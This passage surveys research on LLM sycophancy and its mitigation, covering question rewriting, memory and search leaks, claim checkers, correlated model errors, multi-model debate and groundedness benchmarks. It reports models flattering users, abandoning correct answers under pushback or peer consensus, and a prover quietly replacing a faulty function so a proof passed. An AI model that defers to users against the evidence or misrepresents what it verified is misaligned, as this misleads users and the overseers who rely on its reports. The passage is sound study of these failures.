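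They also report that sycophancy fell sharply when a model was given the answer from a copy of itself that had not seen the user's opinion. But in a minority of cases, the model rejected the copy's answer and agreed with the user. A system can't guarantee that the user's opinion has no effect on the answer if a model that has read the opinion can change the answer afterwards.

Models can also miss details when they redact. When Christian and Mazor let the two models write their own requests to a blinded copy, GPT-4.1 never explicitly mentioned the person's race or gender. But when the models were told to ignore race and gender, 33% of GPT-4.1's requests and 78% of Qwen's still contained gendered pronouns.

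Some instructions work better than a plain "do not be sycophantic". In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added opposite nudges such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case" to debate questions, and measured how much a model's answers differed between them. The plain instruction reduced sycophancy in some of the six models, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with users more than before. A longer prompt with ten worked examples had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the difference close to zero for most models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence.

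That prompt is a serious alternative to rewriting, because it doesn't delete anything the user wrote. But it depends on the model following the steps, and Gemma 3 4B remained clearly sycophantic when the nudge was confident. A model can also treat opposite opinions equally without ignoring them. In the experiment by Christian and Mazor, the redacted description in the same conversation removed any measurable bias towards a race or gender, but individual decisions were still far from the blind ones.

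Telling a model not to accommodate the user can also make it avoid answering. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on real searches. When users stated a wrong belief, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite with reasoning switched off gave correct answers 42.1% of the time and wrong ones 21.6%. With the instruction added, wrong answers fell to 12.3%, but correct answers also fell, to 37.8%. The model answered "uncertain" to the other half.

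### Turning statements into questions

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the most detailed comparison of rewriting with an instruction. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, started with 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether pineapple is an acceptable pizza topping in Italian cuisine. They wrote ten statements to match each question, which gave 440 prompts in total. The statements varied in three ways:

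- **Certainty.** The prompt made a plain statement, expressed a belief or expressed a conviction.
- **Perspective.** Beliefs and convictions began with "I" or "the user".
- **Direction.** The prompt either affirmed or denied the claim.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered every prompt ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the answers from 0 to 3 on each of five traits: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, telling users what they want to hear and seeking approval. Out of a possible 15 points, no answer scored above 11, and the median was 1.

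Models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions and much more when users made statements, a gap the researchers put at 24 percentage points on the scale. Sycophancy was higher when users expressed a belief than when they made a plain statement, and slightly higher again when they expressed a conviction. The scoring may explain part of the gap between questions and statements, because a judge can find little excessive agreement when the user has stated no view.

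Dubois and colleagues then tested ways to reduce sycophancy in response to statements. In one, the answering model rephrased the statement as a question and then answered it. In another, a separate model wrote the question and passed it to the answering model.

| Treatment | Estimate | Share above the cut-off in the example below |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mitigation | 1.13 | 50% |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 35% |
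| Rewriting by the same model | 0.16 | 27% |
| Rewriting by a separate model | −0.55 | 16% |

The estimates come from an ordered logistic regression, which models the odds that an answer scores above each possible cut-off, so they are not points on the 0-to-15 scale. Zero is the average of the conditions in the analysis, so −0.55 means less sycophancy than average, not that the model argued with users. Only differences between estimates matter, and a difference of *d* multiplies the odds by e^*d*. The estimates for no mitigation and rewriting by a separate model differ by 1.68, so the odds of exceeding any given score are about 5.4 times as high (e^1.68) without mitigation. The last column shows the share of answers that would exceed a cut-off after each treatment if half the unmitigated answers exceeded it.

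The order of the results fits the earlier experiments. A model that rewrites the user's statement before answering still has the original in its context, whereas having a separate model rewrite it keeps the original out of the answering model's context. The UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *Ask Don't Tell*, nevertheless recommends adding a rewriting instruction to the system prompt. This is easier to deploy, but it is the weaker version and doesn't change the system's structure.

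Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes", which leaves the opinion in the prompt, barely helped. In a separate analysis, this rewording lowered the sycophancy estimate from 1.42 to 1.19, while the instruction against sycophancy lowered it to 0.73.

The judges are a weak point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers more harshly than GPT-5 by 1.44 on the same kind of scale, a gap nearly as large as the whole effect of separate rewriting. Adjusting for this difference did not change the direction of the results, but both judges were also among the models tested.

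The study used deliberately debatable questions, so it doesn't show whether rewriting makes answers more accurate. It covers only single exchanges with model-written prompts, and newer models have since replaced all three tested models. GPT-4o was already far more sycophantic than the other two, so the benefit may be smaller in current systems.

### Why a question can still give the user away

Rephrasing a message as a question doesn't necessarily remove the user's opinion. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models released up to October 2026 on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

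Many newer models resist the pressure to agree when a user ends a statement with "right?". Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 endorsed the user's choice 32 points less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" but 14 points more often when the statement ended in "maybe?". A developer who tested only "right?" could wrongly conclude that the model no longer needs a rewriter.

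The wording of a question affects the answer even when the user states no preference. On average, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, or 31% when the prompt named both options, Luna and Willow. They said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. So a rewriter that always asks about the user's preferred option can still favour it. Asking "Which is better, Luna or Willow?" avoids this, although the order of the names could matter too.

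Dubois and colleagues give examples of rewritten questions that still reveal the user's view. The statement that Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?" The opposite statement would presumably have become the same question without "not", so the answering model could tell the two users apart. In another example, the rewriter did remove the negative from a statement about hospital stays.

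### How the opinion gets back in

A system may rewrite the latest message perfectly and still pass on the earlier conversation, where the user stated the opinion. Experiments in which models kept the original text show that this can undo much of the benefit of rewriting. Pushback after an answer is especially likely to sway the model. In a study of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 57.4% of its correct answers when users suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one, and 84.7% when users challenged an answer it had already given.

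A message such as "Are you sure? I still think it's theft" contains no complete question, so the rewriter needs the whole conversation to recover the question from earlier messages. The answerer should then answer that question afresh, without seeing any of the conversation, including the previous answer and the user's challenge.

Many assistants save notes about a user and add the relevant ones to later prompts, which can carry an opinion from one conversation into another. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) studies cases where a stored belief, preference or decision influences a new task that calls for factual evidence or updated information. *PersistBench* (2026) defines the failure more narrowly, as a stored belief or personal attribute inappropriately influencing an answer that should be neutral and factual.

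*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with memory than with an ordinary chat history across three memory systems and five models. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, which turns conversations into short notes. This may be because a note such as "the user believes that blocking sunlight is theft" omits the doubts and counterarguments that surrounded the belief. The system should select and clean these notes before adding them to the answerer's context.

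Search is a third route by which the user's opinion can influence the answer. If the system writes its query from the original message, it may search for "court decisions blocking sunlight is theft" and retrieve pages that argue for that view. The answerer then receives one-sided documents, even though it never sees the user's opinion. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often this happens. In the closest evidence, Shapira and colleagues gave models a wrong answer either as the user's belief or as the result of a lookup tool, and the tool result had much more influence. An opinion that returns as a search result could therefore be more persuasive than the same opinion in the user's own words. To avoid this, the system should rewrite the message as a neutral question before it searches, and write the query from that question.

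### The risk to useful learning from context

Making a model less deferential to its users may also make it resist good documents. To find out whether deferring to users and relying on documents share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in two small open models. They used 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user, and estimated how much less likely those responses would become if a given weight were set to zero. They then set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, avoiding those that seemed important for ordinary answers.

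Llama 3.1 8B then gave in to users on 37.5% of held-out questions, down from 57.4%, and its general abilities remained largely intact. But when it was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, its average shift towards that answer also fell, from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds. Its shift towards users' wrong answers fell by a smaller proportion, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift towards users' wrong answers fell by 42%, and the shift towards reliable sources' right answers fell by 25%.

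The researchers also repeated the search for weights using only examples in which models followed reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original search with a new sample of examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism. Prompts against sycophancy had a similar side effect, making models less willing to follow credible sources even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

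This is a strong objection to removing deference through training or broad instructions. It applies less to a rewriter, which doesn't change the answerer's weights or instruct it to discount its context, so the answerer can still make full use of any document it receives. But a rewriter involves the same trade-off, because anything it deletes can't improve the answer.

The results from Liu and colleagues give an idea of the cost. They stated correct and incorrect beliefs to Qwen-Plus, with reasoning switched on:

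| User's stated belief | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.3% | 29.3% | 9.5% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Incorrect | 56.1% | 41.4% | 2.5% |

If more than about 35% of users were right, showing their beliefs to the model would increase the number of correct answers. But the model would also answer more of the questions it would otherwise call uncertain, so the number of wrong answers would increase too unless more than about 77% of users were right. A system that aims mainly to avoid false statements should hide these beliefs unless its users are right that often.

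### How much a user's claim should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a more exact answer:

odds after = odds before × *P*(user holds the belief | it is true) / *P*(user holds the belief | it is false)

Suppose a model gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If users believe such claims 60% of the time when they are true and 40% when they are false, a user's belief should multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability to about 14%. A model that switches sides because of that belief is treating weak evidence as strong. If the user is a specialist whose figures are 95% and 5%, the belief should multiply the odds by 19, raising the probability to about 68%.

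Hiding the user's belief amounts to setting the ratio to 1. This loses little when users have no special knowledge of the subject, but it can lose a lot when they do.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (*BASIL*, 2025) use Bayes' rule to measure deference on questions that may have no agreed answer, such as whether an action is moral. They ask a model how likely a conclusion is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the conclusion were true and if it were false. They use these figures to calculate the probability the model should give the conclusion after seeing the evidence. They then ask the model for that probability directly under three conditions: with no outside opinion, with another person's opinion and with the user's opinion.

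Their measure of sycophancy is the extra shift when an opinion belongs to the user rather than to another person. For Llama 3.2 3B, this was 0.62 in log-odds, which nearly doubles the odds. For GPT-4o-mini, it was only 0.08, compared with a shift of 0.32 for another person's opinion, so most of that model's shift had little to do with the user. This supports the view that deference to users is partly a general response to claims in the context.

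Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy can reduce a model's error. If a model reacts too weakly to evidence, a user whose opinion happens to agree with that evidence can push the model closer to the probability it should have reached. Their standard tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model that starts from a false belief can update perfectly and still be wrong.

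### What the rewriter should remove and keep

A rule that deletes everything a user believes would sometimes delete useful evidence along with the opinion. Suppose a user writes, "I'm convinced that shorter hospital stays after major surgery lead to better recovery." The user's conviction is almost no evidence about hospitals, so the rewriter can replace the message with "How does the length of a hospital stay after major surgery affect recovery?" If the user is a surgeon and adds results from a hospital ward, the rewriter should keep the results and remove the conclusion.

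Another user writes, "My chest has hurt on the stairs since Tuesday. I'm sure it's just a pulled muscle." The answering model needs to know about the pain, when it started and that it occurs on the stairs, because only the user can report these facts. The rewriter can remove the diagnosis, which is an opinion. But a rewriter told to remove anything subjective might delete the pain as well. A fixed list of personal details to remove would not work either, because a person's sex should not affect a loan decision but may matter in assessing chest pain.

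When a user's correction cites a source, the rewriter should pass the reference to the search system instead of deleting it as an opinion. Suppose a user in Thailand asks whether a woman can receive the old-age payment of a sister who died recently, gets an answer based on the outdated law described earlier and replies, "That's wrong. The 2015 amendment added siblings." Deleting this reply would preserve the error. With the reference, the search system can retrieve the amendment itself, so the answerer does not have to rely on the user's account of it. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup result influenced most models nearly as much as a real result.

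Sometimes the user wants reassurance rather than a judgment. Someone whose dog died last night may write, "Please tell me I couldn't have known." Rewriting this as "Could the owner have detected the illness?" changes the request and may produce a cruel reply. Dubois and colleagues recommend exceptions where users explicitly want reassurance, and warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user means. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive validation of people's feelings or conduct, so a method that reduces factual sycophancy may not reduce excessive validation.

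Some messages combine a request for comfort with a factual question, such as whether a dog's medicine was safe. The system can send the factual question to the answering model and have a second model, which sees the whole message, write a kind reply around the answering model's conclusion. Because the second model could soften or reverse that conclusion, a program should insert it unchanged, and a separate check should look for anything in the surrounding text that contradicts it.

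These cases suggest that the rewriter should keep any information that would change the answer of an expert who didn't care what the user wanted to hear.

| Part of the message | What the rewriter should do |
|---|---|
| The user's conclusion, confidence or hope | Remove it |
| A request to support one side | Ask for evidence on both sides |
| Something the user saw, felt or did | Keep it as the user's report, including any doubt |
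| An argument | Keep the reasons and remove the user's endorsement |
| A source | Pass the reference to the search system |
| A wish for comfort or a particular kind of reply | Pass it to the model that writes the final reply |

The rewriter needs to handle arguments with particular care. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 89.7% of its correct answers when users claimed to have reasons but didn't give them, for example by saying only that they had eliminated the alternatives. The rewriter would have had no reasoning to keep from those messages.

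A developer can test the rewriter by reversing the user's opinion and leaving everything else the same. A request for decisions showing that blocking sunlight is theft and a request for decisions showing that it isn't should both become "Does blocking sunlight from someone's solar panels count as theft? Cite decisions on either side, or report that you found none." A rewriter that deletes too much could also pass this test, so the developer should then change a relevant fact and check that the rewritten question includes the change. For example, if the user says that the pedestrian unscrewed a panel and carried it away, the rewritten question should mention that.

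## Checking answers with a second program or model

A model that never sees the user's opinion can still invent a case or misread a passage. A second program or model can check the answer for such errors before the user reads it. How much this helps depends on what the checker can verify and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Suppose a model responds to the sunlight request with "In *People v. Young*, the court held that shading a neighbour's solar panels is theft and fined the defendant $500." A typical system checks this in four steps:

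1. **Split.** It breaks the answer into claims that can be true or false separately. Here these are that the decision exists, that it concerned solar panels, that the court found theft, and that it imposed a $500 fine.
2. **Find evidence.** It looks up the decision, or searches for passages about each claim.
3. **Decide.** A checker compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
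4. **Act.** The system deletes the unsupported claims, revises them, or blocks the whole answer.

Each step can introduce errors. A checker cannot verify a claim such as "the court fined him" unless the claim names the court and the case. Deleting a sentence can make the rest misleading, for example if the sentence reported that a higher court had reversed the decision. A revised claim is new text, so the system has to check it too.

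How well a model checks claims depends as much on the evidence it is given as on the model itself. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 when grading the accuracy of claims. Reasoning and web search did not fix this, but high-quality curated evidence helped.

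Early systems often had the model check itself. In Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method from Meta researchers, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them and revises. In one version it answers the questions without seeing the draft, so that it can't repeat what it wrote. But the same model produces both the draft and the check, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2024) labels the intermediate steps of checking as well as the final verdict, so developers can find out which step fails.

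### What a pass establishes

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | The database contains a matching record | Whether the record is correct and supports the claim |
| Formal checker | The conclusion follows from the stated premises | Whether the premises are true and match the question |
| Language model | The model judged that the evidence supports the claim | Whether the model is right |

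A database lookup is exact but can check only a narrow range of claims. It can confirm that *People v. Young* exists, but it can't confirm what the court decided unless someone has recorded the decision in a form a program can compare. The Licensing Oracle described earlier goes further by comparing whole facts with a graph.

A formal checker tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The premises may be legal rules written in a logical notation, or mathematical axioms in a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if it can verify every step. A derivation that passes the check is correct even if the model that wrote it is unreliable.

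A person or model must first translate the question into formal language, and the checker can't verify that the translation is right. Suppose a model translates the sunlight request into two premises: anyone who takes a neighbour's property commits theft, and a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight bound for a neighbour's panels takes the neighbour's property. A logic checker would confirm that these premises imply the pedestrian commits theft. The mistake is in the second premise, which the checker takes as given.

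Translation errors also occur in mathematics, where the language is much more precise. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. The collection's maintainers have had to fix 291 that didn't match the intended problem. The Lean version of Paul Erdős's problem 124 initially contained an unintended extra assumption. A proof of this weaker statement would have passed even if it relied on the assumption, but the proof that the AI system Aristotle found happened not to use it.

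Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tested ways to catch such mismatches on 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements. Checking that Lean could read the statement caught 41.2% of them, and a language model comparing the two versions caught 63.3%. Their own method has a language model work out what should follow from the original statement and what should imply it, then tests the formal version against these expectations. It caught 89.6% of mismatches and wrongly flagged 3.0% of good translations, but it still depends on a model's reading of the original. *FaithSieve* (2026), which checks mathematical proofs, also has a language model score whether each Lean statement preserves the original meaning.

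A formal proof can pass even when the argument it is supposed to check contains an error. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle produced a Lean version, which passed. The mathematicians later noticed that the draft was wrong because it needed a function that sent different inputs to different outputs, and the one it used did not. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The theorem was true, but the Lean check had not verified ChatGPT's argument for it.

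One remedy is to fix the formal statement before the search for a proof begins. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, used the statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes such as notation. The system searching for the proof therefore could not substitute an easier problem. This works for famous problems, but almost no question users type into a chatbot already has a formal statement.

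Formal checking is still valuable where it applies. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Google DeepMind found that only 6.5% of 200 AI-generated solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". Requiring a Lean proof would have exposed any faulty derivation, but not a correct solution to a misread problem.

### How accurate model checkers are

Most claims in ordinary answers have no formal version that a program could check, so a language model has to judge them. The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of documents and claims. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that each item consists of a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. The test scores systems on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Random guessing would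 score 50% on average.

The best systems score just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% on 29,320 claims for a system that their company sells. The best single model on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026 scored a statistically indistinguishable 79.45%. GauntletScore sends two commercial models questions about each part of a claim, and uses a third unless both are confident that the document supports the claim. On average over the 11 collections, it kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, kept 89.1% but caught only 66.6%.

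Results varied with the material. In summaries of news articles, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while the component model caught 21, partly because the system checked long summaries one sentence at a time, which can expose a single wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, it caught 92.7% of unsupported claims but kept only 71.2% of supported ones, often rejecting the others over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. Results were weakest on ExpertQA, the specialist questions used in the FullCite experiments, where all the leading systems scored about 60%. This is little better than guessing, so the checks are not much use to someone who can't judge a specialist answer themselves.

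Simple rules don't always help. GauntletScore also compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, but this rule rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones.

### What one checker leaves, and what a second adds

Consider an invented answer with 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. It therefore removes 16 unsupported claims and misses 4, while removing 8 good claims and keeping 72. Of the 76 claims that reach the reader, 4 are unsupported, or 5.3%. In general:

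unsupported share after checking = *u*(1 − *c*) / [*u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)]

Here *u* is the share of claims that are unsupported before checking, *c* is the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, and *r* is the share of supported claims that it rejects. With GauntletScore's average rates, 6.5% of the remaining claims would be unsupported, and the checker would have rejected about 14 supported ones.

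Checking becomes less efficient as the answering model improves. If only 2 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the checker in the example would still reject about 10 good claims and catch fewer than two bad ones.

If a system adds a second checker with the same error rates as the first and deletes any claim that either one rejects, the result depends on whether the two checkers make their mistakes on the same claims.

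| Arrangement | Good claims kept | Unsupported claims left | Unsupported share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No checker | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| One checker | 72 | 4 | 5.3% |
| Second checker with identical errors | 72 | 4 | 5.3% |
| Second checker with independent errors | 64.8 | 0.8 | 1.2% |

Two checkers are independent if, among claims of the same kind, the second is no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong. If an independent second checker misses 20% of all unsupported claims, it also misses 20% of those the first checker missed. A second checker with identical errors misses all of them, so it adds cost without any benefit. A developer can measure independence by collecting unsupported claims that the first checker missed and counting how many the second catches. Overall agreement between the two is a poor guide, because accurate checkers agree on most claims by being right.

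Even if the two checkers' errors are independent, deleting every claim that either one rejects raises the number of good claims lost from 8 to about 15. If the system instead deleted only the claims that both reject, it would lose fewer than one good claim, again assuming independent errors, but 8.3% of the remaining claims would be unsupported, a higher share than with one checker.

### Different models, similar mistakes

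Using models from different companies might seem to guarantee independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was close to claim checking, since the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

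effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Its majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

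Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But if the two checkers in the example had the same correlation, about 3% of the surviving claims would be unsupported, compared with 1.2% for independent checkers. A second checker from another company would still be useful, though much less so than if its errors were independent.

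### How models give way to one another

Kohli's judges never saw each other's answers. Models that do see each other's answers can also copy mistakes. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 400 humanities questions that it could answer correctly with high confidence. They then added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer and varied how they presented those arguments. The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

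| What the model saw | Switched |
|---|---:|
| The user asserting the wrong answer | 44.0% |
| Three unnamed arguments | 35.8% |
| Three unnamed arguments and a line stating that all agree | 81.0% |
| Three named models' arguments and the same kind of line | 75.8% |
| The named models' text, placed in the model's own earlier turns | 97.8% |
| The named models' text, presented as the result of a tool | 98.0% |

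The line announcing agreement did more harm than the arguments, and naming the models did not add to the harm. A pipeline that summarises earlier verdicts as "all checkers agree" could therefore cause much of the same harm even if it leaves out the arguments.

Many researchers blame this behaviour on RLHF, which trains models on human preferences. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four families of models before and after instruction and preference training. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model switched answers at least as often as the trained version. For one Qwen model, training reduced switching from 92.0% to 37.9% when the wrong answers appeared in the model's own turns. So this kind of training can reduce the problem, and removing it would not eliminate the problem.

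One dissenting peer reduced switching much more reliably than instructions to resist did. When one of the three peers gave the right answer, switching fell from 75.8% to 5.3% for named peers, and from about 98% to 44.3% for tool results. Stating the right answer without any argument produced most of this benefit. The best defensive instruction reduced switching by 65 percentage points on the attack it was designed for, but by only 14 to 28 points on other versions. These were small models that had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so the exact rates may not apply to current commercial systems.

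### Whether debate corrects errors or spreads them

In multi-model debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Early studies reported that this improved accuracy. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), later work found no significant difference between debating and answering independently once both used the same method to combine the answers.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a model debating for three rounds with a control condition in which each copy revised its own answer for three rounds without seeing the others. Debate beat a simple vote on the first answers by about one percentage point for two of the three models tested, and the gain for the third could have been chance. But after debate, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often than in the control condition, by 3.1 to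 7.4 percentage points.

Most of the agreement came from groups adopting their initial majority's answer. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. The models were small, but the result is a strong reason not to treat agreement after a debate as confirmation.

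Debate can make individual models more accurate without improving their majority vote. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), reading other models' reasoning raised individual accuracy on disputed questions from 42.17% to 45.87%. Majority-vote accuracy across all questions was 77.35% with or without debate, and debate used 57% more tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that debate between copies of one model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy.

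Debate can also reinforce what a judge already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave panels of model judges either well-grounded or mistaken beliefs before a debate. The debate made the well-grounded judges 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate and the mistaken ones 1.7 to 12.6 points less accurate. If a checker starts with the user's false belief about sunlight, a debate could therefore make its verdict worse.

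Debate can still be useful. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that the results depend on the task, the rules of the debate and the comparison, and that debate does better at some computing budgets. A mixed team can also be valuable if something selects the best answer. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared teams with a single model on 42 tasks. A mixed team's win rate was 81% when a panel of judges picked its best answer, about 50% with majority voting, and 18% when a model blended the answers into one. When fully independent judges scored the results, the win rates shrank by 53 to 67%, though the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. The first scores were apparently inflated because the judges selecting the answers weren't separate from those scoring them.

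### Hiding who wrote what

Models may respond to the author of an answer as well as its content. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents this by assigning points to each possible answer. An agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total points. Suppose an agent starts with 5 points for its own answer and 3 for a peer's. If it adds 1 point for an answer labelled as its own and 6 for one labelled as a peer's, the totals are 6 and 9, and it adopts the peer's answer 60% of the time. Without labels, it has no basis for weighting the answers differently. If it adds 2 points to each, the totals are 7 and 5, and it adopts the peer's answer 42% of the time.

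Removing the labels that showed who wrote each answer had a similar effect in practice. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B were compared on medical questions where they disagreed. With labels, a copy adopted its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Switches from right to wrong fell by 64.3%, while switches from wrong to right fell by 14.9%. Accuracy across the benchmarks still stayed about the same; hiding authorship removes a bias but adds no new evidence about the question.

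Dietrich tested whether it matters where a system hides the models' names in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (April 2026). Three models scored 30 political statements, and if they disagreed enough, each saw the others' scores and could revise its own. Hiding the names only at that stage barely changed how far models moved towards the others' scores. When Dietrich also hid the name of the model that supplied background facts, this movement fell slightly in teams of identical models and rose slightly in a mixed team. Dietrich concludes that a test which hides names in only one place can miss peer identity bias.

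That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Dietrich acknowledges that none of the differences is statistically significant. The experiment also included two runs with all names visible, and for the Gemini team and the mixed team, these runs differed by more than the supposed effect of hiding every name. The experiment shows more clearly that models moved towards their peers' scores even when all the names were hidden, so anonymity alone doesn't make later judgments independent.

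### Arrangements that keep checks independent

The best-supported arrangement is to record each checker's verdict before it sees the others' verdicts. The system should base its decision on these first verdicts and treat later discussion as a source of arguments, not extra votes. If one of three checkers objects, the system can pass the claim and the objection to a person instead of asking the checkers to agree. A majority vote would discard the objection, and another round of discussion might lead the dissenting checker to withdraw it.

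Hiding authorship is useful whenever a checker has to read another model's work. The system should remove model names, labels such as "your previous answer", and any statement of how many others agree. It should also withhold the user's opinion, for the reasons given earlier. This takes little effort, but the results from Choi and colleagues suggest that it will mainly reduce bias in the process and may not make the verdicts more accurate.

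Two checkers from different companies, working alone, can still make the same error if they receive the same misleading evidence. For example, if both receive only the misleadingly shortened quotation from *People v. Adams*, both would probably accept it as support for the claim that blocking sunlight is theft. If the second checker instead runs its own search from the neutral question and reads the whole decision, it can find that the court rejected the argument. The experiments by Batra, Choi, Kohli and their colleagues gave every model the same material, so they don't measure how much separate evidence would help. A second search of the same database can't correct errors in it, so for important claims the second checker should, where possible, use a different database as well as a different query.

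## How grounding and sycophancy are measured, and how products perform

Researchers also use checkers to score finished systems. Developers use the scores to compare models and to find out whether a safeguard has reduced errors. But a score depends on the questions, what counts as an error and how often the checker is wrong, so one product can have very different error rates in two tests.

### What a groundedness score counts

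FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind (2024), gives a model a document and a request, such as to summarise the document or answer a question about it. Each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The request writers avoided tasks that called for creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge.

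*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current scoring. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each read the whole response and mark it accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A long summary with one unsupported claim therefore gets the same mark as one that is entirely invented. The final score is the average of the shares of responses that each judge marks accurate.

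An empty response would pass this check because it contains no unsupported claim, and a vague one can pass too. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The annual report supports that reply, but the user learns nothing from it. The judges therefore also decide whether a response addresses the request, and they count one that doesn't as inaccurate. Without this second check, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to write less.

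Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The agreement rates they report imply these counts:

| Judge | Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded responses rejected (of 68) | Agreement with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (in use) | 210 | 33 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 (in use) | 183 | 46 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older prompt | 249 | 10 | 80.9% |
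| Imaginary judge that accepts everything | 252 | 0 | 78.8% |

Overall agreement with people is misleading here because most of the responses were grounded. A judge that marked every response as grounded would agree with people more often than either judge in use. The researchers instead chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses.

If these error rates held for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and one whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%. The rates probably vary between models, since OpenAI's o4 mini scored only 29.3%, though some of its responses may have failed because they didn't address the request. Still, the best models score in the mid-70s, and the judges' mistakes may account for as much of the gap to 100% as the models' mistakes do.

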